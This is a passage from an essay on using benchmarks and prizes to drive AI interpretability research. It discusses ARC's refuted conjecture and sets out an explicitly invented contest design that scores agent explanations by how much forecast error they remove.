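After about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, so the hope is very probably false in general. Even where the property holds, it doesn't identify the methods ARC wants, because evenly spaced sampling often has it too. Much the same gap between the score and the aim appeared in Phase 1. Hilton and colleagues call the work, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem anyway. They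 still find the property useful as a target for AI systems in some cases, and ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work.

This evidence supports targets for problems that researchers already know how to recognise, such as the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied. It gives less support for a single target for "understanding an agent", where a team could raise the score and still miss what matters. Small prizes that expire, combined with grants that don't depend on the score, are a reasonable compromise. A score should not become a condition of release until improvements in it have repeatedly helped people find or prevent faults outside the benchmark.

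### An example of an agent benchmark with a prize

In this invented example, a sponsor offers $100,000 to the makers of explanation methods in a contest. The organisers choose five agents with open weights, including the returns agent, and don't change them during the contest, so entrants can't raise their scores by making an agent simpler or worse.

1. Each team submits a program. For each agent, the program receives the weights, 200 recorded runs and $100 of computing, and writes an explanation of at most 500 words.
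2. After entries close, the organisers write new requests, some of them with changed policies or tools. The returns agent gets 400, of which 100 could lead to rare and costly mistakes, such as refunds for gift cards.
3. The organisers run each request 20 times in a simulated shop. At 4 cents a run, this costs $320.
4. Two language models, the same for every team, forecast the probability that the agent will pay. They do this once with the team's explanation and once, starting afresh, with an explanation from the best black-box method on the same budget. For the ten best entries, separate groups of people make the same forecasts.
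5. The organisers calculate how much of the avoidable error each team's explanation removes:

share removed = (B − E) / (B − M)

Here B is the Brier score with the black-box explanation, E is the Brier score with the team's explanation, and M is the lowest score that the agent's randomness allows. For each request, the organisers calculate p, the share of the 20 runs in which the agent paid. They estimate M by averaging p(1 − p) over all requests and multiplying by 20/19 to correct for the small number of runs. If B is 0.16, E is 0.12 and M is 0.08, the team's explanation removes half of the avoidable error.

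To win, a team must remove at least 10% of the avoidable error on average across the five agents, for both the language models and people. Its explanations must also do no worse than the black-box ones on the rare requests, which the organisers score separately. The team with the best score wins $60,000. Judges award $25,000 for the written report that most improves understanding of the agents, and $15,000 goes to people who report leaks, errors in the scoring or other loopholes. Winners must publish their code. The organisers also publish each agent's success rate and consistency, but pay its developer nothing.

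A year later, the sponsor gives the winning method to investigators who took no part in the contest. They look for faults that nobody planted and that the organisers have confirmed but kept secret, such as the returns agent's reaction to the word "unopened". A second group gets the same budget and the best black-box method. If the first group finds no more faults than the second, the sponsor stops paying for this score.
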